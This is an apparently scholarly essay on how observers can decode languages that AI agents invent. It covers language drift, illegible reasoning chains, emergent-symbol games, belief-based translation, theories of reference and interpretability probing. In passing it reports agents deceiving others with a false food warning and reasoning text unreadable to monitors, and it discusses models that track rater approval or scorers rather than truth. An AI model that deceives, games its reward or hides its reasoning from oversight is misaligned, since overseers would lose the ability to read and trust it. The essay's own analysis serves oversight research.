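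Some words took on new meanings. One pair of models used "punk" for a child in 15 of the 35 captions whose reference translation contained the word "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two. The task reward can't correct this kind of change, because the German output is correct as long as both models treat "punk" the same way.

Drift helped the models less than it appears from the headline numbers. When the researchers froze the first model, so that its English couldn't change, and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.37. Letting the English drift added only about two points.

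Lee and colleagues then tried to keep the messages in English. They rewarded the first model for writing messages that were probable English according to a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, which raised the English score to 21.63 and the German score to 26.88. Adding a reward for messages that matched the picture behind the caption raised the scores to 23.65 and 27.87. So in this game, the pair of models that stayed closest to English also did the task best.

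The models trained only for fluency wrote slightly more probable English than those that also had pictures, but their messages were further from the intended meaning. A monitor that checked only for fluency would have scored the worse messages higher. Lee and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented case in which two agents agree to use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and one lion.

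Some signs of drift are easy to track without a reference translation. In the unconstrained pair, about 65% of the words in a caption's message were distinct, down from 87% before training, and small grammatical words often disappeared. These statistics would reveal the repeated tables but not "punk", which an observer can find only by checking what the word appears with.

The same problem had already appeared in work on agents that talk to each other to pick out an object in a picture. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) reports a higher success rate after interactive training, but says language drift remains the method's main problem and concludes that measuring task success is not enough.

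A language can also drift without any reward. In a naming game, agents have to settle on a name for an object, and each agent treats the names it hears as evidence of what others call it. Suppose two names start with one vote each. Each speaker picks a name with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far, and that choice adds another vote for the name. The first speaker is equally likely to pick either name, but if the choice is "blip", the next speaker will pick "blip" with a probability of two in three. This is a standard probability model called Pólya's urn. The share of votes for "blip" eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If "blip" becomes the more common name, the cause is chance in the early rounds rather than any advantage of the name, and an observer could learn this only from a record of those rounds.

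### Reasoning text that people can't read

Since 2025, researchers have seen similar changes in the reasoning text that language models write before giving an answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance, whereas keeping the language readable did not lower performance in the translation game.

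Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models. Except for Anthropic's Claude models, the models often wrote reasoning that was illegible to people and to other models, then switched back to clear prose for the final answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

The evidence is mixed on whether the illegible parts of a model's reasoning are a private shorthand or junk. Accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to rely on only the legible parts, which suggests that the rest was useful. But when Jose sampled many attempts at the same questions, the less legible attempts were no more accurate than the others. Some of the strange text may be left over from training, where it happened to accompany correct answers.

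Developers have an advantage over outside observers in such cases, because they can save copies of a model during training and use them to trace how its language changed. If the final model uses a word oddly, a developer can look for the first copy that does so and compare it with the one before. An outsider who sees only the released model usually has just the finished language to work from.

### Languages with no human starting point

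When agents start with meaningless symbols, an observer can't trace their language back to a human one. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied such agents in a small game. The game has 64 objects, one for every combination of four colors, four shapes and four styles. The answering agent sees an object. The questioning agent doesn't, but it knows which two attributes to report, such as color and shape. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses the two attributes. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

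They tried three settings, and the agents learned to play perfectly on the training objects in all of them.

| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Can the answerer remember round one? | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and identified each object by a pair of symbols. For example, (14, 31) and (40, 1) both stood for a filled red triangle. This system has no pairs for objects the agents haven't encountered.

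Although the second setting has only three attributes and twelve values to name, the agents did not develop a tidy language. They reused the same symbols for different attributes, and the meaning of an answer in the second round depended on the answer in the first. The agents settled on a language with stable parts only when Kottur and colleagues shortened the list of answers and removed the answerer's memory. In that language, the questioner uses X to ask about color, Y for shape and Z for style. The answer 1 means blue after X and triangle after Y.

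A perfect score in training is therefore no evidence that a language has words in the human sense. Tests on new objects are much more informative, because an agent can describe those objects reliably only if its symbols combine. Even with the third language, the agents failed on about a quarter of them, mostly because the answerer gave a wrong reply to a correct question.

Kottur and colleagues also used copies saved during training to find when each sequence of symbols first took on its final meaning. Most of the questions did so after about 20 passes of training, and the last only after about 170. Accuracy rose from 40% to 80% in the short period when most of the meanings settled.

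### A procedure for decoding

If an observer has only transcripts from the third setting and a list of the objects the agents were discussing, there are four tasks, each of which depends on the ones before it.

The first step is to segment the transcripts into units. In this game the symbols arrive separately, so they are already segmented. In a continuous stream, the observer can look for places where the next sound becomes hard to predict. If "ta" leads to "mi" 95% of the time but a dozen different sounds follow "mi", there is probably a boundary after "mi".

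Next, the observer looks for units that occur in the same positions. X, Y and Z appear only as questions, and the numbers 1 to 4 only as answers. These patterns form a small grammar, which the observer found without knowing what any symbol means.

The meaning of a 1 also depends on the question it answers. When the 1 follows an X, the object is always blue, but when it follows a Y or a Z, the object is blue no more often than usual. If all objects and questions are equally common, an observer who ignored the questions would find that the object is blue in half of the cases in which the answerer sends a 1, compared with a quarter of cases overall, and might decide that 1 loosely means "blue". Any measure that averages over the whole conversation would likewise merge two precise meanings into a vague one.

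Base rates can mislead in the same way. If agents spend 80% of their time near food, a signal that carries no information about food will still occur near it about 80% of the time, and may seem to mean "food".

Finally, the observer alters a signal and watches how the receiver responds. For example, in a game where the object is a red square, the questioner needs to learn its shape and color. The questioner sends Y and receives 2, then sends X and receives 4. If the observer changes the 4 to a 1 in transit and the questioner then guesses a blue square, the questioner is using that symbol to determine the color.

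The first setting shows why this last test is necessary, since a signal can track the situation perfectly without affecting anyone. Even if the questioner's symbols had varied neatly with its task, changing them would usually have made no difference, because the answerer wasn't using them. However, the receiver may never have encountered the changed message, and could be reacting only because it is unfamiliar. Swapping in a symbol from another real conversation is therefore safer than inventing one.

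### Translating by comparing beliefs

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, automated much of the work of relating signals to situations. Their agents play games in which they exchange lists of numbers, for example to avoid colliding at an intersection where neither car can see the other. The researchers had records of people playing the same games in English. They couldn't simply pair the messages that agents and people sent in the same situation, because a person might announce "I'm going" where an agent sends its coordinates.

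They treat two messages as having the same meaning if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. To work out the belief that a message z should produce, they use Bayes' rule. Leaving aside what the listener can already see, the probability of situation x after message z is

p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′),

where the sum runs over all possible situations x′. They do the same for each English phrase and choose the phrase whose beliefs are closest to those of the message, averaged over the contexts in which the message is likely to occur. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the beliefs are identical.

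In a game with two birds, suppose an agent's message makes the first bird 80% likely. The phrase "the red one" makes it 70% likely and "the small one" 30% likely. The divergence is about 0.03 for "the red one" and 0.53 for "the small one", so the method picks "the red one".

Andreas and colleagues prove that a translation with an average divergence of at most D lowers a rational listener's expected reward by at most √(2D), on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, "the red one" can lower it by at most about 0.23. The limit for "the small one" is slightly above 1, so it guarantees nothing on this scale. The proof covers idealized games with a single message. They also tested the method on the driving game and on two games about identifying an object. It did better than a more conventional translation criterion, both at helping players with different languages cooperate and at predicting the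 speaker's situation.

Translating messages by matching beliefs does not always lead to the right action. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, one language has a separate word for "hexagon", while the other can only say that a shape has "few" or "many" sides. The listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. "Many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but only "few" guarantees the right lever. Andreas and colleagues prioritize accurate beliefs because they want people to understand the agents. An engineer who only wanted the two sides to work together might reasonably prioritize correct actions.

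To use this method, the observer needs enough access to know which situations are possible and how likely the agent is to send each message in each of them. The method always returns the closest available phrase, even when every phrase is a poor match. A dictionary made this way should therefore list the divergence beside each entry, so that readers can tell how good each translation is. A close match in beliefs also doesn't show what form the information takes inside the agent.

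### Translation without parallel texts or shared situations

An observer may have only the messages, without access to the game or the human players. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ask when translation could still succeed. Their method is to apply each of a large family of possible translators to all the messages and keep the one whose output is most plausible as English.

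Codebreaking explains why this might work. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so choosing the right one takes about 88 bits of information. English is so predictable that each letter provides about 3.2 bits toward ruling out wrong keys. After about 28 letters (88 / 3.2), usually only one key still produces sensible English.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove comparable results for two simplified models of language and check them on artificial data. Errors become rarer as the unknown language becomes more complex and as its speakers have more in common with the speakers of the target language. The results are encouraging for decoding complex languages, but they depend on several assumptions.

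One condition for decoding a language from text alone is that the language is complex enough to rule out wrong answers. The third language in Kottur and colleagues' game is too simple. There are 6 ways to match the three questions to the three attributes, and 24 ways to match the four answers to the four values of each attribute, which makes 6 × 24³, or 82,944, possible dictionaries. If all objects and tasks are equally common, they all fit the transcripts equally well, and more text wouldn't help. Looking once at the objects being described would rule out most of them.

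The family of translators must also contain one that is at least close to correct. If every translator in it works word by word, but the meaning of a unit depends on the previous message, the search will still return its best candidate even though none is close to correct.

The assumption most likely to fail with a truly unfamiliar system is that correct translations would look plausible to the model of English. If the speakers mostly discuss something that people never write about, the correct translation will look like nonsense and a false one may read much better. Because the translation was chosen for its fluency, fluency can't also be evidence that it is right. An observer could test the translation by holding back some messages, using it to predict what happens after each one, and counting the failures. This test requires some contact with the speakers' world, which the theory was meant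 to make unnecessary.

Messages compressed until they look random are another problem. The cipher can be broken after 28 letters because English is redundant, but a code with no redundancy has no patterns for a codebreaker to use.

### What animal research adds

Sperm whales communicate in short bursts of clicks called codas. In *Contextual and Combinatorial Structure in Sperm Whale Vocalisations*, Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024) analyzed nearly 9,000 codas and found 18 rhythms and 5 tempos that combine with one another. Whales also gradually stretch or shorten their codas and occasionally add a click, depending on the surrounding exchange, and they imitate each other's changes in duration. Researchers had previously sorted codas into a much shorter list of types, so this was a real advance in describing the system, but the codas have not yet been translated.

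Whale researchers have made progress on the segment and distribution steps of decoding and have begun to study context. Context is hard to study because whales spend most of their time far below the surface, where researchers can't easily see which whale is responding to what.

For *Monkey Responses to Three Different Alarm Calls* (1980), Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to wild vervet monkeys when no predator was present. The monkeys tended to run into trees after a leopard call, look up after an eagle call and look down after a snake call, so they were not just reacting to a predator they had seen. The experiment doesn't settle whether the eagle call means something like "eagle" or something more like "look up", which raises the question of what determines a signal's reference.

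Artificial agents are much easier to study than whales, because a researcher who controls the system can replay the same situation a thousand times, change a single symbol, and compare the receiver's behavior. An outsider who only has logs can't run these experiments, so their position is closer to that of the whale researchers.

### When the reader is a model

A language model that reads logs in place of people has learned many human stories and may find them where they don't belong. The AI Anthropologist labels groups of agents from a list that includes coalitions, hierarchies, voting and cultural norms. The list has an option for unexpected behavior, but a model given a vocabulary of human institutions will probably find them. The AI Anthropologist described how one community referred to earlier notes as resembling "academic publication and citation". That may be a fair comparison, but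 agents trained on human writing would also imitate the look of citations without necessarily using them as scholars do.

Coordinates in these logs are easy to misread. Each agent in *TerraLingua* gives locations relative to itself, so (0,6) means "six cells north of me" and refers to different places in different agents' logs. One text orders all beings to report to (0,6), which sounds like a headquarters but isn't a fixed location. Similarly, a note with directions from the cell where it was written would still work for a reader in that cell, but would be wrong if somebody carried it elsewhere. The researchers' instructions explicitly warn the Anthropologist about this, but an observer of a less familiar system may not know which warnings to give.

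Errors matter most for rare events, which are often the interesting ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 events are real deceptions, and a model correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. It will report 288 deceptions, of which only about 31% are real. A second pass by the same model may remove some of the false positives, but it may also repeat the same misinterpretations.

An interpretation is more trustworthy when separate evidence supports it. In one run, an agent left a note warning that there was little food to the south. The note alone could have been an honest mistake, but the agent had written in its recorded reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and keep a clear path for itself. Where no such record exists, researchers can have people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. They can also plant events with a known explanation in the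 logs, or give the model shuffled copies of the logs. If the model finds an equally rich political history in the shuffled copies, it is probably inventing that history.

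## Deciding whether an output refers to anything

An observer can predict how receivers will react to a signal without knowing what it is about. Vervet monkeys would look up after an eagle call whether the call meant "eagle" or "look up". An observer who studies people can usually ask them what they mean. But an artificial system that coins its own terms may have no familiar words to explain them with, and if it does explain them in English, the observer must also work out what the English refers to.

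Philosophers disagree about what makes a symbol refer to a thing. An observer can leave that dispute unsettled but needs to know the main theories, because strong evidence under one can be irrelevant under another.

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He had in mind programs that combine symbols using explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. He compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a symbol leads only to more symbols, never to a horse or an apple. Harnad thought learning Chinese this way would be difficult for someone who already spoke another language and impossible for someone learning a first one.

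Codebreakers manage something like learning a second language from a dictionary written only in that language. Harnad attributes this to their knowledge of a first language and experience of the world. An observer decoding an artificial language relies on the same background. A successful translation therefore shows that the observer can attach meanings to the symbols, but not that the symbols already had them.

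One reply is that the program only needs a connection to the world, such as a camera, but Harnad argued that this badly underestimates how hard it is to pick out the right things. In his own solution, the system first forms sensory copies, which he called iconic representations, and uses them to judge how alike two horses look. It then forms categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and other similar-looking things, and it can attach a name to these. After that, it can learn more names from definitions, just as someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

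In a later exchange, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) estimated that around 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A word is directly grounded for someone who can recognize and manipulate the things it refers to. He argues that language models can't do this, so their words mean something only to the people who read them. A robot that learned to recognize and handle things for itself might have directly grounded words.

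In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied a similar argument to language models, claiming that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so when it uses the word "coconut", the word seems to mean only what the islanders take it to mean.

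Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when somebody asked a practical question, such as how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models now often answer such questions plausibly. This undermines Bender and Koller's prediction but not their main argument, because even a long series of good answers could get its meaning from the reader.

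Coelho Mollo and Millière's more serious reply is that form and meaning are hard to separate. People write about the world, so its structure leaves traces in their text. For example, "red" may appear near "orange" more often than near "green". Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers gave the language model GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colors, and it produced good codes for related colors it hadn't been given.

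A match in structure isn't enough for reference, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge. Something else has to connect the word "red" to red things. If twelve hues were spaced evenly around a circle, someone who knew only how similar they were to one another could match them to twelve words in 24 ways, by turning the circle to any of twelve positions and then either flipping it or not. Real colors are less evenly spaced, which rules out many of these matches, but the general problem remains.

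### Which kind of grounding matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to sights, sounds and movements, relational grounding links it to other words, and epistemic grounding links it to a store of facts. Communicative grounding is how speakers make sure they have understood each other. All four connect representations to other representations, so on their own they don't solve the problem Harnad illustrated with a dictionary, where words are defined only by other words. Only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing itself, would solve it.

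To show that sensory data isn't enough, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. Its word for "football" would have rich links to images and kicking movements, but it would have learned only from records, as the octopus did. This is a good objection to relying on sensory recordings alone, but it is less effective against Harnad's 2023 position, which requires a system to recognize and handle actual apples.

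The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text can provide the information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because they learned the word from others. A language model is one step further removed, since it learns the word from what people have written. The selection can come from fine-tuning, a later stage of training that rewards accurate answers, because accuracy depends on how the world is.

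In a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict may be enough for reference in narrow domains. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track the board, because tracking it helps the model predict the next move.

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but disagrees that anyone has solved the grounding problem. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it is evidence of understanding, and an observer who wants to know what a coined word refers to doesn't need such evidence.

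Two readers of the blog post raised a harder objection. Wolfgang Stegemann pointed out that a thermometer also correlates with temperature. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a fine-tuned model differs from a PID controller, a standard device for keeping something like an oven at a set temperature, since people tune both and judge whether they succeed. Both devices seem to meet the two conditions, because people designed them to carry information about temperature. One response is to accept that they represent temperature in some minimal sense, which makes reference very common. Another is to require that the standard of success come from the system's own needs. An evolved agent that dies when it runs out of energy is closer to meeting this requirement than a chatbot is, although a person still wrote the rule that makes it die.

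### Where a coined word could get its content

Suppose agents foraging in a simulated world start using "ka", a word that isn't in any human language. It could have come to refer to something in at least four ways, and more than one may apply.

The agents' words might have inherited their reference from human usage. If the first note containing "ka" defines it as "food near water", the word refers to whatever those English words refer to, and later agents can pick it up without reading the definition. Saul Kripke described names in much this way in *Naming and Necessity*. Someone introduces a name, and later speakers intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Agents built on language models could inherit a great deal this way, but AlphaZero, which learned only from games against itself, had no human words to inherit.

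Inheritance can also fail, even when speakers mean to follow earlier usage. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland but came to name the island through a misunderstanding. An observer should therefore find a word's earliest definition in the lineage and check whether later agents still apply the word to the same things.

According to a simple causal account, "ka" refers to whatever reliably causes it, as smoke carries information about fire. The account doesn't require human language, so it suits evolved systems. But a signal usually has many reliable causes. If food causes an agent to send "ka", then activity in the agent's sensors and a number in the memory of the computer running the simulation also cause it. Mistakes are also a problem. If agents sometimes send "ka" at a stone that looks like food, then such stones cause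 it too, and the account seems to imply that "ka" refers to food or certain stones, and that sending it at one of those stones is correct.

When a system trains against an automatic scorer, the scorer is another candidate for what the system's terms refer to. A term that seems to be about strong moves or good proofs may instead track whatever earns points. To find out which candidate causes the system to use the term, the observer has to vary the candidates one at a time.

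David Lewis showed in *Convention* (1969) how signals can acquire meaning without anybody defining them. A sender sees which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts, and both players gain if the act suits the state. Each player has four possible strategies, which makes 16 combinations. Two of these always succeed, two always fail, and the other 12 succeed half the time. In the two successful combinations the signals have opposite meanings, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that even players who just become more likely to repeat whatever has worked will reach one of the successful combinations with probability 1.

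If "ka" is conventional, its meaning is specific to one population. Another run of the same program could settle on the opposite meaning, so a dictionary from one run might be useless in the next. An observer can check this by pairing senders and receivers from separate runs. On average across many pairs, they should initially communicate about as well as chance.

Lewis's game also helps to interpret the vervet calls. As long as one act is always best in each state, "eagle" and "look up" describe the signal equally well. When the best response varies, the call works more like a report if monkeys respond to it differently in a tree than in the open, and more like an order if senders choose it according to what they want others to do.

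The fourth possibility is that "ka" got its content through selection. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed different versions of this view. For comparison, a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. According to Dretske, an internal state represents food if it came to control the system's behavior because it indicated food. According to Millikan, a signal's content depends on what had to be true in the past for the signal's user to use it successfully. Both accounts allow for mistakes. If "ka" came to mean food in either of these ways, a "ka" prompted by a stone is false.

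A signal's function doesn't always determine what it refers to, though. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving objects, which in a pond are often flies. The brain signal that triggers the snap might have the function of detecting flies, food, or anything small, dark and moving, and even philosophers who accept this approach disagree about which. The approach also oddly implies that two networks with identical weights could differ in content if one got its weights from training and the other got them by chance.

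Researchers who study evolved software can get better evidence about function than biologists usually can, because they can rerun its history. They can restart the population before "ka" spread, make the word useless for finding food, and see whether it still spreads. With a self-trained model, they would vary what the training rewards. If human raters approved of answers that merely sounded right, a state inside the model might have the function of tracking what convinces raters rather than what is true.

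### Mathematical terms

Numbers have no physical effects, so causal contact and selection do little to help an observer decide whether a mathematical term refers to anything. But mathematical and logical terms have a place in a network of inferences. For example, anyone who accepts "A and B" may infer A and infer B, and anyone who accepts both A and B may infer "A and B". These rules are arguably all there is to the meaning of "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière think learning these relations is presumably enough for logical words, and they leave open whether to call the result reference. Harnad treats mathematics as a purely syntactic part of language, which a machine can do without understanding what, if anything, the symbols mean.

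Mathematical terms can be easier to translate than words for things. Suppose a system calls a whole number n greater than 1 a "vel" if n divides (n − 1)! + 1 exactly. For n = 5 the expression equals 25, which 5 divides, so 5 is a vel. For n = 6 it equals 121, which 6 doesn't divide, so 6 is not. By Wilson's theorem, the vels are exactly the prime numbers, so an observer can prove this translation instead of gathering evidence for it. The proof doesn't explain why the system found this definition useful.

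In some cases, the inferences don't determine which of two terms is which. In plane projective geometry, any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Swapping the words "point" and "line" turns every theorem into another theorem, so an observer with only a system's theorems couldn't tell which of its words meant "point". A mathematician could reasonably say that there is nothing more to find out.

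Some rules of inference don't give a word a usable meaning. Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk". Its rules let one infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Anyone who accepts both rules can infer any statement from any other. Before crediting a coined term with meaning, an observer should check that adding it doesn't allow new conclusions that can be stated without the term. A term with a proper explicit definition passes this test because anyone can replace it with its definition.

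### Food or red?

Suppose the foraging agents have two signals, "ka" and "bo", and food is present in half of the trials. They send "ka" when there is food and "bo" when there isn't in 90% of trials, with errors equally common in both directions. An observer can use mutual information to measure how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the food. Before the signal, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterward there is still a 10% chance of being wrong, which leaves

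H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The signal therefore carries 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

If food always comes in red containers, and every red container holds food, the signal also carries 0.53 bits about "red". More trials of the same type would only make both figures more precise. To tell the two meanings apart, the observer has to add trials with food in blue containers and trials with empty red ones. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents should send "ka" under four readings of the signal, with the same error rate.

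| If "ka" tracks | Food in red | Food in blue | Empty red | Empty blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| red containers | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| food in a red container | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| food or a red container | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

With equal numbers of each type of trial, a signal that tracks food carries 0.53 bits about food and none about color. A signal that tracks food in a red container carries roughly 0.15 bits about each, and so does one that tracks food or a red container. Mutual information doesn't distinguish the last two cases, so the observer should report all four percentages.

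Even if the results show that "ka" tracks red containers, it could still mean "food". Color might be the agents' only way of spotting food, in which case an empty red container would fool them. A simple causal account supports "red", while Millikan's account supports "food", because red containers helped the agents only when they held food. The receivers' reactions would be useful evidence. If they stop trusting a sender after finding several red containers empty, they are treating those signals as mistakes about food.

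If the results show that "ka" tracks food rather than color, the word might still mean "edible", "a source of energy", "a full container" or "come here". To separate these readings, the observer could fill containers with stones, offer food that provides no energy, or see how receivers respond to "ka" when they have no reason to approach.

### Readings that no trial can separate

Some rival readings would fit the results of every test. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist naturally translates this as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing to one means pointing to the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate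 the word for "same". Someone who thinks "gavagai" means a rabbit part can translate the word for "same" as "belongs to the same rabbit as".

Suppose a grid world wraps around, so that every cell has another cell directly to its north. An observer could take each name for a cell to refer to its northern neighbor, and adjust every description to match, so that "has food" becomes "is directly north of a cell that has food". Every sentence keeps its truth value, so truth values alone can't settle which cell a name refers to. Quine thought that incompatible translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that there would then be no fact about which one was right. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of translation.

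The causal and selection-based accounts partly answer this. The agents' sensors respond to the cell containing the food, and that cell fed them, while the cell to its north didn't. These facts are less useful for distinguishing food from undetached parts of food, because an agent that eats one also eats the other. In practice this hardly matters, since the two readings lead to the same predictions. Observers should worry more about rival readings that they could distinguish with a trial but haven't.

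### Charity toward an unfamiliar system

If an agent sends "ka" when it encounters an empty red container, either "ka" means "food" and the agent is mistaken, or it means "red" and the agent is correct. Donald Davidson argued in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) that interpreters always face this problem, because they need to know what speakers believe to work out what they mean, and vice versa. His solution, the principle of charity, is to choose a translation that makes the speakers mostly consistent and mostly right, as far as the interpreter can tell.

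Too much charity makes a translation useless. If "ka" were translated as "food, or whatever the sender mistakes for food", no sender would ever be wrong. Richard Grandy suggested in 1973 that interpreters should prefer translations that make a speaker's beliefs and errors understandable, such as the error of an agent fooled by a red container. Automatic translation can also involve a form of charity. The method Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed keeps whichever translation sounds most plausible in English.

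Charity between people is justified because they have similar senses and needs, so a stranger who speaks as a rabbit runs past has probably noticed the rabbit. An observer has much less reason to assume such similarity in an agent that lives on energy units or a program selected by a checker's scores. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such a system, even if trained on data from people, may track features that matter for prediction, reward or control but don't match the distinctions people draw.

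Davidson thought that if we can't interpret a creature as mostly consistent and right by our own standards, we have no reason to think it has beliefs or is saying anything. This test is too strict for an observer of an unfamiliar system, because a failed translation may only mean that the observer hasn't noticed the feature of the environment that the signals track.

An observer can more reasonably base charity on the system's own circumstances. If a population survived by acting on its signals, the signals were probably reliable enough about whatever its survival depended on. The observer can assume this without assuming that the agents sort containers as a person would. The observer has less reason to expect consistency, since an evolved system may follow contradictory rules in situations that never occur together. Nor can the observer safely assume honesty when agents compete, as the false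 warning about food in *TerraLingua* illustrates.

### Words that change in use

Takashi Ikegami and colleagues have studied the tags people attach to posts on web services. They use the term "semantic evolution" for changes in a tag's meaning that happen as people use it, without anyone having to redefine it. If some users apply a tag to slightly different things or pair it with different tags, later users may pick up the new meaning from those examples.

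The same could happen to "ka". Suppose it tracks food with 90% accuracy in the first half of a run and water with 90% accuracy in the second, where food and water are each present half of the time, independently of each other. Over the whole run, "ka" matches the presence of food in 70% of trials, so it carries 1 − H(0.3), or about 0.12 bits, of information about food, and the same amount about water. An observer who pooled the record might wrongly conclude that "ka" is a vague word for useful things. Dividing the record into periods and translating the word separately in each one is safer.

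Semantic evolution also makes the accounts of content harder to apply. An observer who relies on inheritance will look to the older meaning, and one who relies on convention will look to the current one. An observer who relies on selection has to specify how much of the past counts. For biological functions, Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that recent selection counts, meaning whatever has lately kept a trait in the population. By that standard, "ka" would come to mean "water" once finding water became the reason agents kept using it.

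### A checklist of evidence

An observer who reports that a signal means something could be making any of four claims. The later claims in the table usually take more work to support, though a word the agents inherited from English can refer to something without having its own function in the simulation. For a mathematical term, proving that its definition is equivalent to a familiar one can replace the trials.

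| Claim | Evidence to look for | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlation:** "ka" goes with food. | Agents send "ka" more often with food than without it, in each period of the run. | Agents may be tracking something that accompanies food, such as red. |
| **Use:** receivers act on "ka". | Receivers behave differently when the observer swaps "ka" for another familiar signal and changes nothing else. | "Ka" may be an order rather than a report. |
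| **Function:** "ka" spread because it helped agents find food. | "Ka" doesn't spread in reruns where it no longer helps agents find food. | The same history may also support another reading, such as "energy". |
| **Reference:** "ka" refers to food. | Trials separate food from the known rivals, and agents treat "ka" without food as a mistake. Otherwise, the lineage contains a definition that agents still follow. | There may be a rival that nobody has thought of, or one that no trial can separate. |

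## Studying internal representations that have no human name

An observer who can look inside a system has evidence that its messages don't contain. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can record these numbers, or change them and see how the output changes. They usually start from a concept they already have. To study refusal, for example, they can compare a model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, and find the direction (a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list) that best separates the two. This approach has also worked for sentiment, location, grammatical number and many other concepts, but it can only find concepts that researchers already thought to look for.

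### Distinctions outside the human vocabulary

Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for what they call xeno-representations. These are distinctions that a particular model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts.

An unfamiliar concept can still be in H. For example, anyone who understands "human" and "fish" can understand "mermaid". Arbitrary patterns in the activations are not in M, because the model doesn't use them.

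Nearly everything that researchers have found inside models belongs to H. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's puzzle about why we see no sign of aliens, and attribute it to the search methods. Many of these methods need human labels from the start, and researchers often judge the others by whether people can name the results. The methods do have this bias, but they would have it whether or not models contained any xeno-representations. The scarcity of findings outside H is therefore not a reason to think that models contain none, but the bias is not evidence that they contain any.

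The boundary of H is also unclear. If H covers only the concepts people have now, it will grow as people learn new ones. If it covers every concept people could ever acquire, nobody knows where it ends.

### Identifying a structure before naming it

Pierucci and colleagues only outline their procedure for identifying a structure. The last step is to ask what the structure means, so that researchers don't go back to looking for familiar concepts.

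The researchers first look for a recurring structure, such as a direction that becomes active across many prompts and datasets, preferably one that independent methods also find. They then choose an outcome to measure, which can be familiar, such as refusal, but doesn't have to make sense to anybody. One of Pierucci and colleagues' examples is whether the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter "a".

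Researchers then intervene by steering or ablation. Steering adds some amount of the direction to the activations, while ablation replaces the structure's value with a neutral one. Zero is not always neutral, so researchers have to justify the value they choose.

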